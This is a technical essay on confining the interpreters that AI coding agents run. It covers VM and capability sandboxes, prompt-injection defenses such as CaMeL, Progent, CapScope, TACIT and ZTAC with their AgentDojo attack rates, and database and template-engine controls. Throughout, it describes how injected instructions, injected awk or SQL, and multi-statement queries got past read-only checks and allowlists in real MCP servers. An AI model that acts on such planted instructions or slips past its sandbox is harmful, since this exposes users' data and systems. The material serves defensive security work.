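Firecracker, which is designed for small virtual machines, can start one in under 125 milliseconds with less than 5 MiB of extra memory. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends running agent-written code in isolated computing environments such as virtual machines, with separate environments for users who must not share data.

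Even in a virtual machine, commands can reach whatever the user connects to it. If a user adds a project folder with write access, a command inside can still damage the project. Credentials need the same care. Codex cloud supplies them only while it prepares the environment and removes them before the agent starts work. Claude Code's cloud sessions keep the user's GitHub token outside the virtual machine and use a proxy to issue more limited credentials inside it.

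Another choice is whether to isolate each command or the whole agent. Claude Code's built-in sandbox isolates commands, while Anthropic's runtime, a container or a virtual machine can isolate the whole agent, including its file tools and hooks. In the Mistral Vibe flaw, Vibe's own code ran git, so a sandbox around only the model's commands would not have contained the attacker's program. Anthropic does not consider the built-in sandbox enough for fully unattended work and advises people who turn off permission prompts to isolate the whole agent.

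The first version of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, ran entirely inside a virtual machine. On the host, it could see only the folder the user had selected and Claude's settings folder. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides whether to apply it to each command, so a persuasive prompt injection or a tired user can get a command exempted. Cowork had no such process, and its typical user couldn't be expected to judge a shell command. But Cowork was unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic later moved the part that communicates with the model out of the virtual machine, so the agent can now help fix a failed start, but the code it runs is still confined to the virtual machine.

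## The case for limiting what the interpreter can reach

The sandbox policy in the awk example had to suit a whole coding session, so it allowed far more access than adding up one column required. Capability confinement instead starts a program with no access and gives it handles only to the specific resources its task needs. An interpreter with no handle to the network or to other programs cannot use them, whatever code it receives.

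### Capabilities and ambient authority

*Capsicum* (Watson, Anderson and colleagues, 2010) brought capabilities to Unix. It defines a capability as an unforgeable token of authority. The idea is much older. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) credits a 1966 paper by Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn with joining the naming of a resource to the permission to use it. Hardy's preferred repair for the Tymshare compiler also joined the two.

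With ambient authority, a program opens a file by supplying a path, and the kernel checks whether the user may open that file. The program can therefore request any file whose path it can write. With capabilities, the caller opens the file and passes the program a handle. The program can read through that handle but has no operation that turns a path into a new handle.

Suppose a process holds the handles *h*₁ to *h*ₙ, and let ops(*h*) be everything a process can do through *h*, including through any further handles it obtains that way. For any inner program *p*,

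effects(*p*) ⊆ ops(*h*₁) ∪ … ∪ ops(*h*ₙ)

The inner program does not appear on the right-hand side, so nobody has to parse it.

An operating-system sandbox also limits the interpreter regardless of the inner program's text. The practical difference is that an administrator usually writes a sandbox policy once for many commands, whereas the caller chooses handles for each run. If an agent's harness opened the data file, passed it to awk and supplied one handle for output, an injected awk program could misreport the total but could not read the user's correspondence.

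### Dedicated tools and argument separators

The weakest form of this approach restricts the calls the model can make but doesn't reduce what the program itself can do. Instead of a shell, the developer gives the model dedicated tools, such as one that searches files for text. Ordinary code, called a handler, checks the model's input and builds the command. In its October 2025 post, Trail of Bits calls this the facade pattern and ranks it "significantly better than safe commands but less safe than sandboxing".

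Lists of safe commands rank lowest because common programs together have hundreds of options. Blocking every option would break useful functions, and blocking only the dangerous ones requires knowing them all. With a dedicated tool, the developer chooses the options and the model fills in a few fields. Trail of Bits also values having a single place to check input, with reusable validation code.

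A handler can still make mistakes. A common one is to add the model's text to a command without marking it as data, which allows argument injection if the text begins with a hyphen. Since the program a handler starts normally has the user's full authority, the risk of mistakes is a good reason to rank dedicated tools below sandboxes, which Trail of Bits considers the most effective defence available.

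Trail of Bits recommends two precautions. The handler should pass the arguments as a list, with shell processing switched off, and it should put a separator before any text from the model. A handler that searches a notes file might use this list:

`["grep", "-F", "--", text, "notes.txt"]`

Each item in the list reaches grep as one argument, so spaces and punctuation in `text` have no special effect. The double hyphen marks the end of the options. The `-F` option makes grep search for the literal text instead of treating it as a pattern.

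A separator protects only arguments that hold data. The awk program is an ordinary argument, so awk runs it with or without a separator in front. A safer handler keeps the model from supplying any awk code. It contains a fixed awk program and accepts only a column number from the model, after checking that it is a number.

Where sandboxing isn't possible, Trail of Bits advises developers to combine dedicated tools with separators, and to drastically shorten their lists of safe commands if they have no such tools. It also recommends logging every command and asking the user to step in when a chain of tool calls looks suspicious.

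### Interpreters without file or process functions

A fixed awk program can do only what its developer foresaw. If an agent needs to write its own code, the developer can instead provide an interpreter built without functions that open files or start programs. The program that runs the interpreter (the host) supplies the data and collects the result. awk's --sandbox switch has a similar purpose, but a caller can forget to use it. Restricted template engines and database roles apply the same idea to templates and database queries.

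Removing functions from a large language takes care, because programs may still be able to reach them indirectly through other features. Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, have agents write in a subset of Scala that forbids unchecked type conversions and reflection, a feature that lets a program inspect and manipulate its own parts. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) raises a related objection to restricted versions of Python, whose reflection and dynamic typing make programs hard to analyse. It recommends a small purpose-built language with bounded loops and simple conditionals.

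### File descriptors in Capsicum

An interpreter that can't reach anything is of limited use, so the strongest designs let the host grant it access to named resources one at a time. Capsicum does this for ordinary Unix programs. Watson and colleagues built it for FreeBSD, a Unix-like operating system, by extending file descriptors, the numbers a process uses to refer to its open files and connections.

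A file descriptor resembles a capability, since a process can't forge one but can pass it to another process. But it can grant more access than its holder needs. For example, a process with a read-only descriptor can still change the file's permissions. Capsicum attaches a list of permitted operations to the descriptor, chosen from about 60. A process can make a weaker capability from one it holds, but not a stronger one.

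Wrapping descriptors would achieve little if the process could still open other files by name. The process therefore enters capability mode, which cuts it off from global namespaces, the shared naming systems for resources such as files, processes and network addresses. Its descendants inherit this mode, and none can leave it. A process with a capability for the folder /lib can open files there but not the system's password file. It also can't start a program in the usual way, by giving its path.

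Programs that open everything they need at the start are easy to adapt. Watson and colleagues added two lines to tcpdump, which displays network traffic, so that it entered capability mode before it began to interpret packets. But tcpdump could still read keystrokes through its handle to the user's terminal, so they had to restrict that handle separately. The program also could no longer look up hostnames, because a library didn't open its configuration file until the first lookup. They solved this by sending lookups to a separate service.

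Confining the compression tool gzip took 409 new lines, about 16% of its source code. The main program opens the files and passes an input and an output handle to a confined process that does the compression. This adds a constant 2.4 milliseconds. Dividing an old program can also break it in ways a compiler doesn't catch. The confined version at first ran faster than the original because Watson and colleagues had forgotten to pass it the user's chosen compression level.

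Watson and colleagues also discuss a proposal that would suit an agent's harness. A shell would keep the user's authority, open the files itself and start each program in a pipeline inside its own sandbox. Programs that only read input and write output would need almost no changes, but those that open other files by name would need more work.

### Imported functions in WebAssembly

WebAssembly is an instruction format that web browsers and many other programs can run. A WebAssembly program, called a module, can do calculations and use its own block of memory, but it has no instruction for opening a file or contacting a server. The module lists the outside functions it needs as imports, and the program running it, called the host, must supply them before the module can run.

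Suppose a developer compiles an awk interpreter to WebAssembly, and the host supplies only two functions, one that reads the next line of a data file and one that prints text. awk's system() then has nothing to call, so the developer must leave it out or make it return an error. The host also decides how much each function can do. A function that reads one file gives the module much less access than a function that opens any file by name, though a list of permissions might describe both as "file access".

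Trail of Bits lists WebAssembly as a promising kind of sandbox and notes that NVIDIA has explored it for agent workflows. The WebAssembly runtime, the software that executes the module, enforces the module's limits itself, whereas Capsicum relies on the kernel. The runtime works inside an ordinary process that may have the user's full authority.

### CaMeL and Progent

Agent researchers have also applied capabilities and least privilege to tool calls. Google DeepMind's CaMeL, published in 2025, separates the user's instructions from untrusted data. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works:

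1. A privileged model receives the user's request, but no untrusted text, and writes a plan in a restricted version of Python.
2. An interpreter runs the plan and makes its tool calls.
3. When the plan needs a fact from untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to a quarantined model that has no tools, and stores the answer in a variable.
4. The interpreter tags every value with its source and with who may read it.
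5. Before each tool call, a policy written in Python examines the arguments and their tags, and allows or denies the call.

If a user asks an agent to message Bob, the plan might be to read a chat channel, extract Bob's address and send the message. A malicious post in the channel could change the address the quarantined model returns, but it could not add a step to the plan. A policy could also block messages to any address that came from an untrusted source.

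AgentDojo is the usual test for such systems. It simulates banking, office, Slack and travel tasks and plants instructions in the data that tools return. Odersky and colleagues list CaMeL's published results beside those of their own system, TACIT. The percentages are the share of user tasks the agent completed.

| Model and system | Banking | Office | Slack | Travel | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
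| Gemini 2.5 Pro with CaMeL | 52.8% | 53.8% | 48.6% | 1.4% | 0 of 963 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with TACIT | 56.9% | 50.5% | 40.0% | 64.3% | 0 of 963 |
| o4-mini-high with CaMeL | 62.5% | 81.4% | 68.6% | 74.3% | 1 of 963 |
| o4-mini-high with TACIT | 59.0% | 52.9% | 47.6% | 68.6% | 1 of 963 |

CaMeL confines the interpreter that runs the model's plan by letting the plan affect the outside world only through tools. It doesn't confine an interpreter that a tool runs. If a tool runs awk, CaMeL can check the tool call, but awk then has whatever authority the tool gives it.

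Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) leaves the agent's design unchanged and checks each tool call against a policy. Each rule in the policy names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments. A rule might let the agent post to Slack only if the recipient is Alice. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more.

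Progent applies a new policy automatically only when the current policy already allows every call that the new one does. An automated solver checks this, so the language model can't add permissions without approval. An organisation can leave that approval to a person or to a fixed setting.

On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, a benchmark with ten agent scenarios, Progent cut the success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Task completion stayed about the same. These tests approved every policy expansion automatically, to simulate a careless user. With a person reviewing the policies, no AgentDojo attack succeeded, and only 6% of policy changes were expansions that needed approval.

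Progent controls which tools the agent may call but does not confine an interpreter. If the tool is a shell and the argument contains an awk program, a Progent rule has the same difficulty as any other rule that compares text. Shi and colleagues also exclude attacks that stay within the permissions the task needs. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent's guarantees depend on the policies being correct and complete, and that people can easily make mistakes when writing them by hand.

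### Tool permissions in 2026

Several 2026 systems extend CaMeL without changing what it confines. One of them, CaMeLoT, checks the whole plan before it runs, so it can reject a plan that would disconnect a computer from the network without the required approval. Because the check simplifies loops, it may also reject some safe plans.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that CaMeL's protection can fail when one agent delegates work to another. The first agent may put untrusted data into its request, and the second treats the request as a trusted instruction. Their version sends instructions and data through separate channels. In their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with separate channels. The last improvement is small on average, but it removes a failure that CaMeL's design was supposed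 to rule out.

CapScope, by Bouras and colleagues, gives each agent its own permissions. Before any agent reads the project's files, a language model uses the user's request and the file names to predict what the task will need. Ordinary code turns the prediction into a fixed upper limit on permissions. One agent can then have permission to run tests but not edit source code, while another can edit the code to fix a bug.

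Bouras and colleagues ran each of four arrangements 75 times on small Python repairs with planted instructions. The unwanted action occurred in 47 runs without restrictions, 46 with a fixed denylist, 33 with a policy written for the task but shared by all agents, and 3 with CapScope. With CapScope, the agents completed 68 repairs and averaged 316 seconds per run, compared with 72 repairs and 145 seconds without restrictions. The experiment used one model and five simple bugs, so larger projects might expose more gaps in the predicted permissions.

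Bouras and colleagues acknowledge that, under CapScope, permission to run a test program also permits whatever project code that program loads. They rely on a sandbox to contain that code. *AGENTCAP* (2026) issues signed, short-lived permissions for particular actions and resources, which a gateway checks before it forwards a tool call. The paper warns that limiting a permission's scope is not enough if an attacker can manipulate the arguments of a legitimate call.

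### Confined code in 2026

TACIT applies capabilities to the code an agent writes. The agent submits Scala programs, and the compiler rejects any that use capabilities they don't have. For example, a program can request a folder and receive a handle that works only inside one block of code. The compiler rejects attempts to keep the handle for later.

TACIT can mark the contents of sensitive files as classified. Code may transform classified text only with functions that hold no capabilities, so those functions can't print it, save it elsewhere or send it. When Odersky and colleagues tested this with a project that contained secrets, no secret reached the agent's output in 131 trials per model. Without the classified marking, secrets leaked in 2 trials with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 11 with MiniMax M2.5.

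Writing Scala did not make the agents much less capable. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems, MiniMax M2.5 solved 41.7% with TACIT and 43.3% with ordinary tools. Odersky and colleagues call TACIT's task completion on AgentDojo comparable to CaMeL's, but with o4-mini-high it was almost 29 percentage points lower on office tasks.

TACIT's guarantee doesn't cover external commands started by Scala code. TACIT only checks those commands against a list of permitted ones, so an awk program started this way can do as much as it could under any other allowlist. For this reason, Odersky and colleagues recommend adding a sandbox.

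*Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) deals with external programs directly. In Commey's system, ZTAC, the agent runs in a process that can't read project files, start programs or use the network. It can only send requests to a broker, a separate program that opens files and runs commands for it. The broker identifies the actual file or program a request refers to, checks it against the policy and, when acting on the request, verifies that it is still the same file or program.

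Commey argues that no check on arguments can make a general interpreter safe, because such an interpreter accepts any program as an argument. The broker therefore runs every external program in a kernel sandbox with no network access and no ability to start other processes. An interpreter can still read and write most of the project, so it gets one broad handle to a folder instead of one for each file.

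In Commey's test of 74 attacks, 66 succeeded against an allowlist, 56 against an allowlist with a typical command sandbox, and 2 against ZTAC. ZTAC also held 14 attacks for a person to review, so part of its protection depends on that person's judgement. It completed 43 of 46 harmless operations but only 4 of 7 longer workflows.

| System | Source | What it limits | Does it confine an interpreter? |
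|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Nikolaou and colleagues | Tool calls and the data passed to them | Only the one that runs the plan |
| Progent | Shi and colleagues | Tool names and arguments | No |
| CapScope | Bouras and colleagues | Tool calls, separately for each agent | No |
| AgentCap | *AGENTCAP* | Tool calls at a gateway | No, but suspicious behaviour can trigger sandboxing |
| TACIT | Odersky and colleagues | What the agent's Scala code can use | Yes, except in external commands |
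| ZTAC | Commey | What the agent and the programs it starts can reach | Yes |

### Broad handles

A handle to the user's whole home folder or a function that runs any command restores most of the original problem. The formula for effects(*p*) still holds, but its right-hand side includes nearly everything. Developers will often be tempted to grant broad handles, because narrow ones make tasks fail visibly and broad ones usually cause no trouble.

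A process can also keep handles it doesn't need by accident. Watson and colleagues found that the part of FreeBSD's program for obtaining a network address that already ran with reduced privileges could still send arbitrary entries to the system log, change the program's database and use a raw network connection. Capsicum's library for starting sandboxes closes every descriptor that the developer hasn't chosen to pass on.

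A program with two narrow permissions, one to read a private file and one to send messages, can leak the file without exceeding either. Both attacks that succeeded against ZTAC hid a secret in traffic to a permitted server. *LACUNA* (2026) grants capabilities for one phase of a task at a time, so code that reads a file need not have network access. TACIT's classified values and CaMeL's tags address the same problem by tracking the data.

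An attacker can still deceive an agent whose permissions are well chosen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a screen with a mouse and keyboard. The agent's plan includes alternative steps for different situations, and a misleading button can make the agent take the wrong one. The attacker cannot add an action to the plan but can influence which planned action the agent takes.

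### Flaws in the runtime

Capability confinement also depends on the software that enforces it. A bug in a WebAssembly runtime might let a module write outside its own memory and take over the host process. TACIT relies on its own library and an experimental feature of the Scala compiler. Commey found eight flaws in ZTAC while building and testing it. In seven of them, ZTAC checked a name that could refer to something else by the time it was used, which is the error ZTAC was designed to prevent.

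Formal proof can reduce this risk. Garby and colleagues (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, present an agent harness with machine-checked security theorems about how information flows through its interpreter. Such theorems don't cover an ordinary program that a tool starts outside the interpreter.

A developer can also limit the damage by confining the host process. A module that escapes a WebAssembly runtime gains all of the runtime's authority, which may be the user's full authority. If the runtime runs in Capsicum's capability mode with handles to one data file and one output, the escaped module can reach only those two, unless the kernel also has a flaw.

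## SQL, jq and template engines

SQL has its own permission system, so a database server can let a user read one column of a table but not the next, whereas an awk process can read all of any file it opens. jq has no such system, but its language can do much less than awk's. Template engines range from almost powerless to fully programmable. These differences strongly affect how well each remedy works.

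### Three ways to restrict an SQL query

Suppose a shop keeps its orders in a PostgreSQL table called `orders`, with columns for the order number, the customer's name and the date. An agent may count the orders but may not read the names. The query it needs is short:

`SELECT count(*) FROM orders;`

A tool between the agent and the database could check the text of each query and reject any that contains `customer_name`. This would stop the obvious request, but a query for all columns returns the names without mentioning that column, and a view or function may return them under another heading. The rule would also reject a harmless query that mentions the column only in a comment. A stricter rule could accept only the exact text above, but then the agent couldn't count last week's orders. Any rule in between needs an SQL parser that interprets queries the same way as PostgreSQL's, and a record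 of what every view and function in the database does.

The tool could instead run the query in a read-only transaction. A transaction is a group of statements that the database treats as one unit. According to PostgreSQL's *SET TRANSACTION*, read-only mode blocks statements that change rows (except in temporary tables), create or drop objects, or alter privileges, but it "does not prevent all writes to disk". The server parses the query itself before deciding whether to refuse it, so a parser mismatch can't arise. But the agent can still read the names, because the restriction applies only to changes. An administrator can make read-only the default for a session, but an individual transaction can override it.

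The third option is to connect with a role that lacks the privileges to do harm. A role is PostgreSQL's term for a user or a group of users. An administrator could create a role called `agent` and give it access to two of the three columns:

`GRANT SELECT (order_id, placed_on) ON orders TO agent;`

The agent can now count last week's orders. It can also count all the orders, because PostgreSQL allows a query that uses no particular column if the role can read at least one. A query fails if it asks for the names, for all columns, or for the number of orders under a certain name. The role can't change the table either. The server checks which columns a query uses, so nobody has to predict how the agent will phrase it.

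Administrators can still make mistakes with privileges. PostgreSQL's *GRANT* warns that granting access to a whole table and then revoking it for one column has no effect on that column, because the table-wide grant still applies. A role's privileges combine those granted to it directly, those it inherits from groups, and those granted to `PUBLIC`, which means everyone. If `PUBLIC` can already read `orders`, the grant above restricts nothing. The agent's role should be neither the table's owner, which has every privilege on it by default, nor a superuser, the database's equivalent of root, which can access everything regardless of the grants.

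### A view of the orders

The administrator could restrict the agent further with a view, which is a stored query that users can treat as a table:

`CREATE VIEW daily_orders AS SELECT placed_on, count(*) AS orders FROM orders GROUP BY placed_on;`

If the agent's role can read only this view, the agent can get the number of orders for each day but can't look up individual orders. According to PostgreSQL's *Rules and Privileges*, the database checks the agent's right to use the view, but normally checks access to the underlying table against the privileges of the view's owner. The agent therefore needs no access to `orders` itself.

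A view reliably hides columns but not rows. PostgreSQL may run a function from the user's query before it applies the view's row filter, and the function can reveal rows the filter would have removed. An administrator can prevent this by setting the `security_barrier` attribute, which is off by default because it can make queries much slower. `daily_orders` has no row filter, so it doesn't need the attribute.

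Even with `security_barrier`, a user might learn something about hidden rows from a query's running time or its query plan. PostgreSQL's documentation advises people worried about such leaks to consider granting no access to the data. That is sound advice for highly sensitive records, but most organizations would accept the risk for a table of orders.

### SQLite's authorizer callback

SQLite is a library that reads a database file directly. It has no server and no roles, so a program that can open the file can normally read everything in it. A developer can restrict a connection with an authorizer callback, a function that SQLite calls while it compiles a statement. According to SQLite's *Compile-Time Authorization Callbacks*, SQLite passes the callback a code for each action the statement would perform, along with details such as the table and column. The callback can allow the action,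 reject the whole statement, or tell SQLite to ignore the action. When told to ignore a column read, SQLite substitutes NULL, SQL's marker for a missing value.

For the shop's orders, a callback could follow four rules:

1. Allow SELECT statements.
2. Allow the `count` function.
3. Allow reads from `orders` if the column name is `order_id`, `placed_on` or empty.
4. Deny everything else.

The third rule includes an empty name because a plain count refers to the table without reading any column's value. SQLite reports such a read once, with an empty string in place of the column name. A developer who didn't know this might block the only query the agent needs.

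Denial is better than "ignore" for an agent. Suppose the agent counts one customer's orders. If SQLite replaces every name with NULL, no row matches, and the agent may report zero as a fact. The agent would at least learn from an error that it lacks access.

An authorizer callback has a large advantage over a separate command checker because SQLite passes it each action while compiling the statement it will run, so the check and the execution share a parser. Claude Code's checks for sed needed their own parser. The callback's developer still has to decide which actions are safe, but doesn't have to find them in the SQL text.

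The callback is off by default, and each connection can have only one at a time. It runs only when SQLite compiles a statement, so it doesn't limit how long an approved query takes. SQLite's documentation suggests lowering the library's resource limits as well. SQLite may recompile a statement during execution if the database's structure has changed, so the developer must leave the callback in place until the statement finishes.

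The callback applies only to the connection it is registered on. An agent that can also run shell commands could read the names by opening the same file with another program. The developer therefore has to build the callback into a dedicated tool and use a sandbox or a separate user account to keep the agent's other commands from accessing the file.

| Control | Can the agent change the orders? | Can it read the names? | Main weakness |
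|---|---|---|---|
| Text rule | Only if the rule misses the statement | Only if the rule misses the request | The rule and the database may interpret a query differently |
| Read-only transaction | No, while the transaction lasts | Yes | Part of a query may run outside the transaction |
| Column privileges | No | No | Another grant may give wider access |
| Access to `daily_orders` only | No | No | Another grant may give wider access |
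| SQLite authorizer | No | No | Another program may open the file |

### Flaws in database tools for agents

In November 2024, Anthropic released a reference PostgreSQL server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the common standard for connecting models to tools. The server let agents inspect a database and run queries but was supposed to stop them from changing it. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) describes how this protection failed.

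The server started a read-only transaction, ran the agent's query and rolled the transaction back. This design relied on each query being a single statement. PostgreSQL's read-only mode worked as documented, but the library that passed queries to PostgreSQL accepted several statements in one string, so part of a query could run after the read-only transaction had ended.

Datadog's patch sends each query as a prepared statement, which can't contain more than one statement. It also closes the connection after each call. The original server kept connections open and reused them, so one query could alter a connection's settings and make other users' queries fail. Datadog Security Labs still recommends a role with few privileges, but points out that it wouldn't have prevented these failures. A role limits access to data but doesn't isolate sessions from each other.

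The fix was slow to reach users. A researcher had reported the flaw eight days after the first release, and Datadog reported it independently on 1 April 2025. The makers of the Zed editor, who maintained their own copy of the server, released a corrected version on 9 April, the day they received the patch. Anthropic corrected its source code on 29 May and archived the project the same day, but the published package remained unpatched and was still being downloaded about 21,000 times a week in August.

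Node.js Security found the same one-statement assumption in an MCP server from the database company Xata. The maintainers responded by removing the server's code from their repository.

A PostgreSQL server from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, relied on checking the text of each query against a list of forbidden SQL, but the list was incomplete. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026), an attacker who placed SQL in content that the agent processed might be able to change data despite the read-only restriction. AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026), published five days later, describes a more serious failure of the same component. The check did not block a documented PostgreSQL feature for exchanging data with other programs. AWS fixed both flaws in version 1.1.7.

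The more serious flaw could let an attacker run operating-system commands on the database server, but only if PostgreSQL was self-hosted and the agent's role had superuser rights or the privilege to run programs on the server. With an ordinary role, PostgreSQL would have refused the statement that the checker missed. AWS calls a dedicated role with minimal privileges "the strongest control", because the database enforces it whatever SQL it receives, and treats the list of forbidden SQL as an additional layer.

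AWS also advises administrators to "force read-only transactions at the role level". If they do this by making read-only the role's default in PostgreSQL, a transaction can still override it, so it is the role's lack of write privileges that reliably prevents writes.

Other servers have probably made similar mistakes. Draxlr's *MCP Servers for SQL* reports that the researcher Maximilian Hildebrand found ways past the read-only restriction in 14 SQL servers in 2026. The causes included incomplete denylists and queries with several statements. Draxlr gives the wrong year for Datadog's study, so its summary of Hildebrand's work may also contain errors.

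Microsoft's SQL MCP Server has a more restricted design (Microsoft, 2026). An administrator lists the tables, views and stored procedures it may expose, and can limit the fields and operations available to each role. The shop could expose `orders` without the name field. However, the protection depends on the configuration, and Microsoft's simplified example gives anonymous users every permission on a table of customers. The shop should also restrict the server's database account in case the server has a flaw.

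### jq's filters and options

jq can count orders too, if the shop stores them as a JSON array in a file:

`jq 'length' orders.json`

In a jq command, the quoted text is the filter, which selects, combines and rearranges data. The jq language has no function for writing a file or starting another program, but jq's command-line options can open files. The jq manual lists one option that reads the filter from a file, two that load the contents of a named file into a variable, and another that changes where jq looks for modules, which are files of jq code.

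The filter and the options therefore need different rules. Most filters are harmless if jq receives only files that the agent may read, so a harness can leave their text largely unchecked. File names in the options need the same check as any other attempt to read a file. This check can't be skipped on the grounds that jq processes only JSON, because one of the options can load a file in another format.

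A checker must interpret the options before it can tell what the other arguments are. Normally, jq reads the first ordinary argument as a filter and the rest as names of input files. If an option tells jq to read its filter from a file, that first argument is the file's name instead. Another option makes the remaining arguments plain strings, so jq no longer opens them as files. A checker that judged arguments only by their position could check a file name as if it were a filter.

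Besides processing its input, a jq filter can load modules and read environment variables, which often hold passwords and access keys. A harness can start jq with an empty environment and refuse filters that load modules. In Bashkit, a Rust package with its own version of jq, the `env` filter returns variables that the surrounding program supplies, not those of the real process.

jq has no equivalent of column privileges. If the agent can write any filter and read `orders.json`, it can print the names. The harness could have a trusted command make a copy first, using `map(del(.customer_name))` to remove every name, and give the agent's jq only that copy. Or it could fix the filter and let the agent supply one value:

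`jq --arg day 2026-11-02 'map(select(.placed_on == $day)) | length' orders.json`

jq passes the date to the filter as a string and doesn't interpret it as jq code, whatever it contains. This is as safe as a fixed awk program with a checked column number, but the agent can only ask how many orders came in on a given day.

### Mustache, Jinja and Twig

Mustache, a template engine available for many programming languages, has almost no logic. In the template `Dear {{name}}, we have sent order {{order_id}}.`, the engine replaces each name in braces with a value. Mustache can also repeat a section for every item in a list or omit it if a value is missing, but a template can't contain calculations or code that calls a method.

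If the shop passes a Mustache template only order numbers and dates, the template can't print customers' names. The developer controls what the template can reach by choosing the data, much as a host chooses which functions a WebAssembly module can import. Many versions of Mustache also accept functions in the data, and passing one gives the template more power than passing plain text.

Jinja, a template engine for Python, supports expressions, loops and method calls. Its optional sandboxed environment checks these while the template runs. By default, it blocks Python's private and internal attributes and any method that a developer has marked unsafe. Templates can still call other public methods, so a method called `send_invoice` could send an email unless someone has marked it unsafe. The developer therefore still has to consider every object the template receives.

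Twig, a PHP template engine, takes the opposite approach. Its sandbox lets a template use only the tags, filters, functions, methods and properties listed in a security policy. This is safer in principle, because a method nobody considered stays unavailable.

Symfony's *Twig 3.27.0 released* explains, however, that Twig had always permitted two tags and three functions, even if the policy didn't list them. A new strict mode requires developers to list them, and version 4.0 will require this by default.

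Twig's sandbox also failed to check some method calls. PHP can convert an object to text by calling a special method, and a template can trigger this conversion without naming the method. According to Symfony's *Twig 3.26.0 released*, Twig looked for such conversions only in a fixed list of syntax types, which omitted many, including comparisons. Twig's developers changed the design so that each syntax type declares which of its parts need a check. Adding the missing types to the old list would have fixed the known cases, but new syntax could have caused the same flaw.

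Another flaw affected applications that sandbox only some templates. GitLab's *CVE-2026-24425* (2026) reports that one check didn't account for which template was running, so Twig could treat a sandboxed template as unsandboxed.

### Craft CMS's permitted classes

Craft CMS, a system for managing websites, lets some users write Twig templates. It first used a denylist to stop these templates from calling dangerous PHP functions. GitLab's *CVE-2026-28783* (2026) reports that the list left out several of them. In March 2026, Craft's developers removed the list and added a setting that turns on Twig's sandbox. GCVE's *GHSA-5fvc-7894-ghp4* (2026) notes that the setting was on by default only for new projects, so existing sites stayed exposed to part of the problem until someone turned it on.

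The sandbox's allowlist was too broad. Craft's policy could allow a whole class (a type of object) instead of listing its methods one by one. Craft's developers had marked the base class for articles, users and uploaded files as safe, which templates needed for ordinary work. But these objects also inherit methods from Yii, the PHP framework Craft is built on, and the policy allowed those too. According to the August 2026 advisory GHSA-f5wm-88jv-g5hx, reproduced in GCVE's *CWE-693*, one inherited feature let a template run arbitrary code on the server even with the sandbox on.

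An attacker needed an account with access to Craft's control panel. Four earlier advisories had involved the same Yii feature, so the developers knew it was dangerous, but the policy still allowed it indirectly. The developers fixed the flaw in versions 5.10.7 and 4.18.3. SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-72781* describes the fix as a tighter allowlist that no longer implicitly allows inherited framework classes.

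An agent that writes templates would be in the same position as the control-panel user in Craft's case, though that flaw did not involve an agent. The agent's developer would have to check what each permitted object inherits as well as what the object's own class defines.

### What carries over to shell tools

Column privileges require an interpreter that can distinguish columns. An operating-system sandbox controls access to whole files, so it can't let awk read the dates in an orders file but not the names. For shell tools, the practical substitute is a reduced copy of the file, as with jq. This works with any program because the copy doesn't contain the names. Unlike a database view, the copy goes out of date when new orders arrive, and the harness has to protect the original from the agent's other commands.

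SQLite's authorizer is harder to reproduce because it depends on the interpreter reporting each action before running the program, and ordinary awk and sed have no interface for this. Their `--sandbox` switches disable certain functions and can't permit one file while refusing another. A developer could add an authorizer to awk's source code, but would have to maintain a separate version of awk.

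The advantage of a restricted role carries over more easily to shell commands. PostgreSQL enforces the role's limits however the agent writes its query, and a sandbox limits the files and connections a shell command can use, however the command is written. PostgreSQL also runs as a server under its own account, so the agent has to send it requests and normally can't open the data files. Awk opens files itself, but Commey's broker gives shell tools a similar separation.

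How well a database role protects data depends on what the agent can reach outside the database. If the user's home folder contains an administrator's password and the agent can run shell commands, the agent could log in with that password and bypass the restricted role. The shop would need a sandbox to hide the password as well as a role to hide the names.

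## Whether command checks can be made complete

Unlike a database role or a sandbox, a command checker has to understand an inner program to limit it, and people disagree about whether a checker can recognise every dangerous form a command might take. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody can reliably predict what a shell command will do before it runs. *GuardFall* (Ben Simon, 2026) argues that most current checks fail but that a known design would fix most of the problem.

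A complete check stops every command that would break the rules, which is what soundness means for recursive validation. It may still refuse harmless commands, and whether people keep it on depends largely on how many it refuses.

Three obstacles keep command checks from being complete: options that the checker's developers have classified wrongly or not at all, parser mismatch, and code in files that the command text does not show. Better option tables and parsers help with the first two, but the checker still can't examine code in files it doesn't open.

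### Unknown options

A program has a finite list of options, usually documented in a manual, so a developer could in principle classify them all. But a harmless-looking program can have one option that gives it a very different function. Formal, a software company whose developers use Claude Code, found that a common build command has an option that specifies another program to run during the build. In Ben Simon's survey of agents, ordinary programs with destructive options got past more checks than any kind of disguised text did.

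A small calculation shows why a careful developer can still get a table wrong. Suppose the table covers 300 options, and the developer has an independent 0.5% chance of misclassifying each one. The chance of at least one error is

1 − (1 − 0.005)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.78

or about 78%. These inputs are invented and describe no real checker. With the same 300 options, the developer would have to misclassify only about one in 5,800 to bring the chance of any error down to 5%.

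Real errors would probably not be independent, since someone who misunderstands one convention may get several options wrong. Not all errors would be dangerous, either. Marking a harmless option as dangerous gives the user an unnecessary prompt, whereas marking a dangerous option as harmless lets a dangerous command through the check.

A developer could reduce this risk by classifying only the 30 most useful options and having the checker refuse the rest. At the same error rate, the chance of at least one error would be 14%. safe-chains also rejects options it doesn't recognise.

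### Parser mismatch

Some checkers parse a command into a syntax tree and then compare the raw text of each part with their rules. Ben Simon writes of these checkers that "lexing is not evaluation." The tree shows where one command ends and the next begins, but not what each part will become after Bash expands it.

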